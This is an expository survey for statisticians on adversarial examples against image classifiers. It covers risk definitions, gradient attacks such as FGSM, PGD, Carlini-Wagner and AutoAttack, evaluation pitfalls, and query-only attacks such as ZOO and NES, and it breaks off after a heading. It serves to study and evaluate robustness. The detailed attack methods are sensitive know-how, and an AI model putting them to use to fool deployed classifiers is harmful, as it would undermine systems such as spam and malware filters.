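# Adversarial Examples for Statisticians: Generation, Defence and Open Problems

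## What an adversarial example is and which risk it defines

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. The usual illustrations come from image recognition. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs of a bagel that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels one a bagel and the other a piano. Logistic regression and tree-based models are vulnerable too.

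People who ran spam filters met the problem first. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could get past linear filters by adding innocent words to their messages. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues used attacks that follow the model's gradient to evade nonlinear classifiers, which many researchers had hoped would hold up better. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep image classifiers with changes that a human viewer typically could not see. The 2021 review by Li and colleagues brought the subject to statisticians. It appeared online in *The American Statistician* in January 2022, with code in Python and R.

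### The classifier and its attacker

A classifier for K classes takes an input x and returns a vector f(x) of K scores. Its predicted label c(x) is the class with the highest score. Many authors read the scores as probabilities, but Li and colleagues warn that very often they are not. A loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. Training usually minimises a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the score for the true class. Evaluation mostly uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if c(x) differs from y and 0 otherwise.

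The attacker starts from a pair (x, y) and may replace x by any x′ in a perturbation set B(x). This set is usually a norm ball, which contains all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the attack radius. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no coordinate may move by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm limits only the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few coordinates. A radius can be interpreted only if its norm and scale are known. A change of eight brightness levels out of 256 is a radius of 8 if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but 0.031 if they run from 0 to 1. If all 3,072 values of a small colour image move by 0.031, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7.

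An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose, such as "piano" for an image of a bagel. In some applications, only one kind of error is useful to an attacker. For example, a malware author wants the model to classify a malicious program as benign.

### Standard risk, adversarial risk and the gap between them

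Let (X, Y) be a random input with its label. The standard risk under 0-1 loss is the ordinary error rate, R(c) = P(c(X) ≠ Y). The adversarial risk lets the attacker move first:

$$R_\varepsilon(c) = P\big(\text{some } x' \in B(X) \text{ has } c(x') \neq Y\big).$$

For a general loss L, the risk is E[max L(f(x′), Y)], where the maximum is over x′ in B(X). Under 0-1 loss, robust accuracy is 1 − R_ε(c).

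Any ball around x contains x itself, and a useful identity follows from that alone. The attacker can win in two ways, and they exclude each other. Either c(X) ≠ Y already, and the attacker can leave the input as it is, or c(X) = Y and some other point of B(X) gets a wrong label. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$R_\varepsilon(c) = R(c) + P\big(c(X) = Y \text{ and some } x' \in B(X) \text{ has } c(x') \neq Y\big).$$

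The last probability is the boundary term. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) stated the identity for two classes, where the boundary term is the probability that an input is correctly classified and lies within ε of the decision boundary. The argument above also holds for more than two classes and without a norm.

The standard risk R(c) is also the success rate of a simple attack. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and waits for a mistake. The boundary term is the additional risk when the adversary can alter inputs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore criticise defences that raise the error on clean data, because these make the test set attack easier, whatever they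 do to the boundary term.

In a one-dimensional example, two classes are equally likely, X is distributed as N(+1, 1) when Y = +1 and as N(−1, 1) when Y = −1, and the rule is c(x) = sign(x). By symmetry, both classes have the same error rate, so we can compute it from the positive class alone. Without an attacker, the rule errs when X falls below 0, which has probability Φ(−1) = 15.9%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An attacker with radius 0.5, half a standard deviation, subtracts 0.5 from the input, so every X below 0.5 produces an error and the error rate nearly doubles to Φ(−0.5) = 30.9%. The boundary term is the probability that X lies between 0 and 0.5, which is 15.0%.

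| Attack radius ε | Standard risk | Boundary term | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | 15.9% | 6.8% | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.0% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 34.1% | 50.0% |

In this example, sign(x) has an adversarial risk of Φ(ε − 1) at radius ε. A rule that always answers +1 has an adversarial risk of 50% at every radius, so it beats sign(x) when ε > 1, even though sign(x) is the best possible rule when inputs are not perturbed.

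As a function of ε, the adversarial risk is also a distribution function, and a statistician may find it easiest to think of it that way. For each pair (X, Y), let D be the size of the smallest change that produces an error, with D = 0 if the model is already wrong. Apart from ties at the edge of the ball, R_ε(c) is the probability that D ≤ ε. Some papers report the risk at one radius and others report the mean or median of D, all of which summarise the same distribution. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists both approaches as common. In the Gaussian example, D has median 1 and mean 1.08. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) argues for looking at the whole curve of risk against ε, because a conclusion drawn at a single radius depends on the radius chosen.

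The definition moves the input but keeps the label fixed at Y, which assumes that no change within the ball alters the correct label. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where this assumption fails. Inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the true label flips every ε along the line. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a standard risk of 0 but an adversarial risk of 100%, because each point has a neighbour within ε that belongs to the other class. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) contrasts this "constant-in-the-ball" risk with an "exact-in-the-ball" version, which compares c(x′) with the correct label at x′. Under the exact version, the same classifier has risk 0. The constant version is more common, partly because it doesn't require labels for points that were never observed. It makes sense only while the ball is small compared with the distance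 between classes.

These definitions don't specify what the attacker can see, which affects how close a real attacker comes to the worst case. An attacker with full access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. Score access reveals only the output f(x), and label access only c(x). Li and colleagues call the three settings white box, soft-label black box and hard-label black box. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that papers use the same box terms for different assumptions, so it is safer to list what the attacker sees. Following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A model that withstands attacks with full access also withstands attacks with less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

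### How this differs from contaminated data

Statistics has had a theory of robustness since the 1960s, but for a different problem. In Peter Huber's contamination model, the sample comes from (1 − η)P + ηQ, where P is the distribution of interest, η is a small share, and Q can be any distribution. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad observations that can drive it arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to a sample mean, while moving the median that far takes about half the sample. This corruption happens before the fit, affects a few observations, and has no limit on its size. Its counterpart in machine learning is data poisoning. An attacker who makes adversarial examples acts after the fit and can change every test input, but each by at most ε.

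Protecting the training sample against corruption gives little protection against adversarial examples. Suppose that in the Gaussian example the analyst does not know the class centres and puts the threshold midway between the two sample means. A single training value of a million ruins this rule, and replacing the means with medians repairs it. But at best the medians recover the threshold 0, which gives the classifier sign(x) again, and its adversarial risk at radius 0.5 is still 30.9%.

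The two models look more alike when stated in terms of distributions. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) collects several definitions of the risk, including one in which the adversary perturbs the whole data distribution. Moving every input by at most ε produces a distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original, meaning that one can pair draws from the two distributions so that the draws in each pair are at most ε apart. Huber's adversary can move a small share of the probability any distance, while the test-time adversary can move all of it by at most ε. Li and colleagues would like to use the breakdown point to score defences, but such a score needs its own definition.

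### Choosing the perturbation set

The analyst must first specify which changes the attacker may make. Norm balls are the default because they are simple to state and to optimise over, but choosing the radius ε takes judgement. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Szegedy and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm but never derived a formal threshold for "small". As a rule of thumb, the 2015 paper suggested finding the average distance a training point must move to become a training point of the opposite class, and treating changes ten times smaller as harmless to the label. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter condition, that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart. The overlapping Gaussian classes violate this condition for every positive ε.

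Norms can also be poor measures of how different two images look. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but, for most images, a large one in any ℓp metric. A Wasserstein ball around an image handles this case. Wasserstein distance treats brightness as material and multiplies the amount moved by how far it moves, so a one-pixel shift counts as a small change. (This ball surrounds a single image, whereas the ∞-Wasserstein ball above surrounds the data distribution.) For rotations, one can bound the angle instead of a distance in pixel space.

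Other researchers have tried to learn a perturbation set that matches human perception more closely. Mangal and colleagues see a weakness in any set that relies on a second model to judge similarity, because an attacker can fool that model together with the classifier, and a proof of robustness that relies on the second model then guarantees nothing. For text and software, the set is discrete. An attacker swaps words for synonyms or rewrites a program without changing what it does, and a radius in the defender's feature space may not describe either kind of change.

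Gilmer and colleagues turned these doubts into a general objection by asking what real attackers need. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally must keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with crude cropping. Spammers compose their images from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The group looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Knocking over a stop sign takes no expertise and works every time, so an attacker has little reason to alter the sign subtly, which is the literature's favourite example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who starts from a random test input and moves it within a norm ball.

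Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence of the time in a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The defence had withstood many attacks within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Its robust accuracy fell to 0% when they changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digits legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random place and angle also caused errors, with a median of six queries to find one.

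A reply came within a year, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the reply and the original critique. Carlini and colleagues grant that norm balls represent real threats poorly and that withstanding norm-bounded changes does not make a model safe. But they argue that failing this test is still informative, because a model that breaks under norm-bounded changes will almost certainly break under realistic ones. Mangal and colleagues also defend the norm ball as a minimal requirement. They acknowledge the criticism that it is both too weak, since real attackers do not stay inside a ball, and too strong, since it gives the attacker control over every pixel.

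If a norm ball lies inside the set of changes that a real attacker can make, failure on the ball implies failure in the field, because the adversarial risk over the ball cannot exceed the risk over the larger set. Where the attacker cannot reach the whole ball, the inference is only plausible. For example, someone who puts stickers on a sign does not control the light or the camera, and malware authors often cannot set the detector's features one by one. Whether defences built for norm balls help against other changes is an empirical question. Gilmer and colleagues reported that they seemed not to, but Mangal and colleagues cite later findings that they can. Norm balls are still used in theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent treatment of deep learning theory, acknowledges that the common norms model human perception imperfectly but keeps them because they define the threat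 in explicit mathematics.

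## Computing adversarial examples with full access to the model

An attacker with full access to the model keeps its parameters fixed and searches the perturbation set for an input with a high loss. This optimisation problem has an exact solution for logistic regression but not for neural networks. Attacks on neural networks therefore either apply the linear solution repeatedly in small steps or look for the smallest change that alters the label.

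### The exact attack on logistic regression

Code the labels as −1 and +1 and let P(Y = +1 | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the model classifies x correctly, and the loss log(1 + exp(−m)) rises as the margin falls. Adding δ to the input changes the margin by y Σ w_jδ_j. Under the ℓ∞ norm each δ_j can take any value between −ε and ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can minimise the sum term by term:

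$$\delta_j = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j), \qquad m_{\text{attacked}} = m - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

Every coordinate moves by ε, against the sign of its weight if the label is +1 and with the sign if the label is −1. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best perturbation is parallel to the weight vector and reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂.

Suppose the model has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and no intercept, and the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) has label +1. The margin is 1.1, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 75%. An attacker with radius 0.1 changes the input to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 3.5, so the margin falls by 0.35 to 0.75 and the probability falls to 68%. To change the label, the attacker needs a radius of 1.1/3.5 ≈ 0.314.

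For any correctly classified input, the same division gives the smallest change that produces an error, D = m/‖w‖₁. An analyst can therefore compute the whole risk curve of a linear classifier from its test margins, without running an attack.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) applied this solution to a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They also gave the worst-case loss, log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)), and minimising it resembles ℓ1-penalised regression.

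Li and colleagues used a much smaller radius on images of zeros and ones. They fitted a logistic regression without intercept to 12,665 images and tested it on 2,115. On a scale of 0 to 256, their attack had a radius of 8 (0.031 on the unit scale) and took 40 steps of size 1. It reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 72.96%, increasing the number of errors from 1 to 572.

A single step of size 8 would have produced the same images as the 40-step attack. In a linear model the sign of the gradient is the same at every input, so all steps point the same way. The first eight move each pixel to the edge of the ball, and the other 32 leave it there. No other change within the radius lowers the margin further, so 72.96% is the model's exact robust accuracy on these test images. The same argument would hold if pixels had to stay between 0 and 256, because the allowed set would still be a box and the attacker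 could still treat each pixel separately.

### From one step to many

A network's loss does not depend on the input through a single linear score, but it does have a tangent plane at x. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also supplies the gradient with respect to the input, at the cost of one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the linear solution to the tangent plane:

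$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

At a radius of 0.25, the fast gradient sign method caused a network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The tangent plane describes the loss well only near x, and a full step of size ε may overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update rule is

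$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and Π projects the result back into the ball around the original x. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative loss.) For an ℓ∞ ball, projection means resetting any coordinate that has moved by more than ε to the nearest limit. For an ℓ2 ball, it means shrinking the whole change to length ε, and the attacker steps along the gradient instead of its sign.

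The steps together must be long enough to cross the ball. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 or 20 steps of size 2 in a ball of radius 8, both measured on the 0–255 scale.

They started each run at a random point of the ball. An attacker can also restart several times and keep the best result, as one does when maximising a likelihood with several modes. To see how much the start matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 random points on each of five images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, although the maxima were far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima.

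Even so, restarts made the attack more effective. A small difference in loss can change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, accuracy was 93.2% after a single run of 40 steps and 91.8% after one of 100. With 20 restarts, accuracy fell to 90.4% for 40 steps and 89.3% for 100. Under the one-step attack, it was 95.6%.

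The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks is far wider for networks without such training. Li and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST and a standard 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images from each dataset.

| Dataset | Attack radius ε | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.58% | 75.98% | 69.42% |
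| MNIST | 0.2 | 98.58% | 17.66% | 6.47% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.58% | 2.63% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 93.34% | 56.46% | 5.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 93.34% | 50.85% | 0.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 93.34% | 47.61% | 0.01% |

For a linear model the last two columns would be equal, but on CIFAR-10 they differ greatly. Raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers accuracy under the single-step attack by less than nine percentage points, while the iterated attack at 0.03 leaves one image in 10,000 correctly classified. An analyst who tried only the single step would conclude that this network withstands the attack on nearly half of all images.

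### Penalising the size of the change

Both methods above maximise the loss within a fixed budget ε. One can instead include the size of the change in the objective. The same choice arises in ridge regression and the lasso, where one either bounds the norm of the coefficients or adds a multiple of it to the sum of squares. In a convex problem the two forms give the same set of solutions, but a network's loss is not convex in the input, so this equivalence can fail. A constrained attack estimates the adversarial risk at one radius, while a penalised attack estimates D for each input, which lets the analyst plot the risk against the radius.

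Szegedy and colleagues used a penalised form in their first attacks on deep networks. The best-known version comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In its ℓ2 form, the attacker minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,g(x'), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big\{f_y(x') - \max_{i\neq y} f_i(x'),\ 0\Big\}.$$

The scores f_i are the network's logits, the values that the final softmax layer would turn into probabilities. The function g is a hinge, positive while the true class has the highest score and zero once another class matches it, so the attacker gains nothing by raising the other class's score further. For a targeted attack, g measures how far the chosen class's score is below the highest score.

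The attacker has to search for the weight c. If c is small, staying near x lowers the objective more than changing the label does. If c is large, the label changes, but the optimiser may perturb x more than necessary. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library, runs a binary search over c and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. It also writes each pixel as a rescaled hyperbolic tangent of a free variable, which keeps pixel values in range without projection.

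In the three-coordinate example, the search has an explicit solution. For small c it is δ = −(c/2)w, and the margin falls in proportion to c until it reaches zero at c = 2m/‖w‖₂² = 0.42. For larger c the solution stays the same, with the perturbed input on the decision boundary.

The elastic-net attack of Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues (2018) adds β‖x′ − x‖₁ to this objective. It is based on the elastic-net penalty that Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced for regression in 2005. Setting β = 0 recovers the Carlini-Wagner attack. The ℓ1 term sets some coordinates of the perturbation to exactly zero, as the lasso does with regression coefficients. In the linear example, coordinate j moves by max(c|w_j| − β, 0)/2, so coordinates with small weights do not change. According to Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that the resulting examples fool other models more often and that the attack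 can complement adversarial training.

The table shows the change with which each attack brings the example's margin of 1.1 to zero.

| Attack | Change to the three coordinates | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | −0.314, +0.314, −0.314 | 0.314 | 0.544 | 0.943 |
| Carlini-Wagner | −0.419, +0.210, −0.105 | 0.419 | 0.480 | 0.733 |
| Elastic net, β = 0.5 | −0.490, +0.120, 0 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.610 |

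The sign step is best in the ℓ∞ norm and worst in the other two. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) also finds, on threes and sevens, that a step along the gradient itself produces nearly the same error rate as the sign step, with less distortion.

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output scores of a first. It had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks, one each for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, succeeded on every image. (The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels.)

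The hinge can also be used as the loss in a constrained attack. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 30 steps with this loss reduced accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy. The choice of loss hardly mattered on that network, but on some others it determines whether the attack works at all.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, the main weakness of many robustness evaluations was that the inventors of each defence also tuned the attack used to test it, choosing its step size, loss and number of steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks with no parameters for the user to tune.

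Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, a projected gradient method that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and adds momentum, so each move carries over part of the previous one. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size was the same at both checks. The large early steps let it explore the whole ball before smaller steps refine the best candidate.

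One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein devised, the difference of logits ratio. With z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ for the three largest logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes neither the predicted labels nor this loss. If the first class is correct, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give a loss of −0.5, and so do logits of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. Cross-entropy does change, because the probability of the true class is 87% in the first case and rounds to 100% in the second. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of the loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The untargeted loss needs at least three classes and the targeted variant at least four, so two-class problems require another loss.

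The third attack, FAB, repeatedly approximates the decision boundary with a plane to find the smallest change that alters the label. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Each restart begins from a random point at half the distance of the best adversarial example so far. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

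The combination helps because the four attacks fail on different models. One CIFAR-10 classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD but 0.00% under the version with the new loss. On another, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. AutoAttack changed little where earlier attacks had already worked well. It lowered the published figures for the networks of Mądry and colleagues by 1.1 percentage points on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10, which fits their conjecture fairly well. The drop on MNIST came mostly from Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

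AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four components. Some groups run a reduced version to save computing time. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB as too weak to matter for its models and cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, which gives accuracies about half a percentage point above those on RobustBench. The Carlini-Wagner attack is also still used, for example alongside AutoAttack in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

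The choice of attacks is much wider than these papers suggest. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes 29 methods. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares 102 attacks on nine networks, allowing each attack the same number of forward and backward passes. It scores each attack by how close its curve of accuracy against radius comes to the lowest curve achieved by all the attacks combined. The four best were Auto-PGD; σ-zero, which minimises the number of altered pixels; DDN, which minimises the ℓ2 norm; and PDPGD, which needs less computation than Auto-PGD on large images. AutoAttack does not include the last three, so a network that does well against it may still be vulnerable to a better attack, especially under norms other than ℓ∞.

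### How an attack goes wrong

An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, but any example it does find can be confirmed by running the model. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a faulty attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

The simplest fault is stopping the attack too early. In the experiment on zeros and ones, five steps of size 1 would have covered only five eighths of the radius. An analyst can detect this by adding steps and restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack had not finished, but accuracy that levels off doesn't prove that it has. Croce and Hein ran projected gradient descent with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off below the value that Auto-PGD reached, whatever the step size.

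The choice of loss usually matters more than the step rule. Across 43 models, projected gradient descent at its best setting left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the difference of logits ratio. Switching to Auto-PGD lowered these averages by only 0.8 and 1.9 points.

Cross-entropy fails when it saturates. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

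where p_i is the softmax probability of class i. If the model is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0. Every term is then tiny, and rounding can turn the computed gradient into exact zeros. The sign of zero is zero, so the input does not move. Croce and Hein found almost nothing but zeros in the gradients of one CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 81.30% without an attack and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but AutoAttack brought it down to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, was enough to make the ordinary attack far more effective. This is a case of gradient masking, and the share of zeros in the gradient reveals it directly.

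Comparing attacks can also expose a fault, because an attacker with gradients should normally do better than one with only scores. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the four parts of AutoAttack separately for this reason. It finds that Square Attack, which uses only scores, is the weakest, as expected in a sound evaluation. The opposite order calls for a closer look, but it does not prove that a defence is worthless. Square Attack was the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. One of those models has a provable robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack shows that the true figure is at most 93.96%. That model was therefore robust, even though the gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples.

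Some reported accuracies are clearly impossible. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1, after testing only the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

An attack may fail because of its code. Cinà and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10 from several libraries. One implementation scored 90.9% on their scale, while the one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Logistic regression provides a quick first check because the right answer is known. Without limits on pixel values, an ℓ∞ attack should lower every margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, and an attack that achieves less on a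 linear model will not be reliable on a network.

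## Computing adversarial examples from queries alone

An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can often still submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker must then use a limited number of these queries to estimate what an attacker with full access would compute exactly. The number of queries matters because each one takes time and money. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) give the example of a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 per thousand predictions, so an attack with a million queries would cost $2,400.

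An attacker can recover a logistic regression model with d input coordinates from d + 1 well-chosen queries. The log-odds of the returned probability equal w·x + b, so each query gives one linear equation in the weights and the intercept. For the three-coordinate model above, the attacker needs four queries and can then apply the exact solution. A neural network isn't linear, so the attacker has to estimate its gradient again at each new point in the search.

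### Finite differences

Let F(x) be a loss that the attacker can compute from the returned scores. The obvious estimate of its derivative in coordinate j is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{F(x+he_j)-F(x-he_j)}{2h},$$

where e_j is the unit vector of coordinate j and h is a small step. The even terms of the Taylor expansion cancel, which leaves an error of order h². Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, plugged this estimate into the Carlini-Wagner attack. They computed its hinge from logarithms of the output probabilities, and since a difference of log-probabilities equals the difference of the corresponding logits, this recovers the original hinge without access to the logits.

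Each coordinate of the gradient takes two queries, so one full gradient takes 1,568 queries on MNIST (784 pixels), 6,144 on CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) and 536,406 on Inception-v3, a network that takes ImageNet photographs as 268,203 input values. With full access to the network, backpropagation needs only two passes.

The step h needs some care. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, bound the error of the whole gradient by

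$$\sqrt{d}\left(\frac{Mh^2}{6}+\frac{\tau}{h}\right),$$

where M limits how fast the second derivatives change and τ is the largest error in a returned value. A large h gives bias and a small h amplifies noise, much as with a bandwidth in kernel estimation. The two terms are equal at h = (6τ/M)^{1/3}. Chen and colleagues used h = 0.0001, which works when the scores come at full precision. If a service rounded its scores to two decimals, both queries would nearly always return the same number and the estimated derivative would be zero. The same happens with a random forest, whose score is a step function of the input.

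At each iteration, ZOO picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their derivatives and updates only those coordinates, which avoids computing the full gradient. For large images, it first searches over a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation, enlarged to the size of the image, and later refines the grid. It also samples more often from regions where the pixels have already changed a lot. With at most 1,500 iterations per image, or 384,000 queries for the derivatives, ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images.

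One of the failures was the bagel image that begins the standard illustration of this subject. Chen and colleagues then tried the harder task of making the network classify it as a grand piano, a class to which the network had given a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues brought to this problem, replace F by its average over a Gaussian cloud around x. Let u be a standard normal vector, φ_h the normal density with standard deviation h, and F_h(x) = E[F(x + hu)]. Written as an integral, this average depends on x only through the density, so one can differentiate the density and leave F alone:

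$$\nabla F_h(x)=\int F(z)\,\frac{z-x}{h^2}\,\varphi_h(z-x)\,dz=\frac{1}{h}\,E\big[F(x+hu)\,u\big].$$

The sample mean of F(x + hu)u/h is therefore unbiased for the gradient of F_h. Its bias as an estimate of the gradient of F is of order h², and is zero if F is linear or quadratic.

The variance is a much bigger problem. Close to x the function is almost constant, and the constant part contributes F(x)u/h to each term. This has mean zero but a standard deviation of |F(x)|/h in every coordinate, a thousand times |F(x)| at the value h = 0.001 that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used. Pairing each direction with its opposite, which statisticians know as antithetic sampling, removes it:

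$$\frac{1}{2hm}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[F(x+hu_i)-F(x-hu_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

If F is locally linear with gradient v, each pair contributes (v·u)u, which has mean v and total variance (d + 1)‖v‖². Averaging m pairs therefore gives a root-mean-square error of ‖v‖√((d + 1)/m). On MNIST, 784 pairs use the same 1,568 queries as coordinate-wise differences, but their error is as large as the gradient, whereas the coordinate-wise estimate would be exact. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient would take 78,500 pairs. Berahas and colleagues find more generally that the number of random directions needed for an accurate gradient grows in proportion to d, as it does for coordinate-wise differences, but with larger constants. They see no advantage in random directions for standard optimisation.

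NES works well for attacks mostly because an attack can succeed with very inaccurate gradient estimates. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used 50 queries (25 pairs) to estimate each gradient of Inception-v3. By the formula above, such an estimate has a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. But errors in successive steps are independent, so they partly cancel while the signal adds up. The group's targeted attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. If the gradient barely changed over those steps, the pooled directions would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. The attack used hundreds of times fewer queries than ZOO did on the bagel, but the comparison is loose because the bagel was one hard image and ZOO minimises an ℓ2 distance.

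Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured this tolerance. They gave a random 20% of the coordinates the correct gradient sign, chose the other signs by coin flip, and took a single step of size 0.05. This changed the label of more than 60% of ImageNet images. In a linear model such a step would lower the margin by a fifth of ε‖w‖₁ on average, and a fifth of the full reduction is often enough to change an undefended network's label.

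### What the attacker knows about the gradient beforehand

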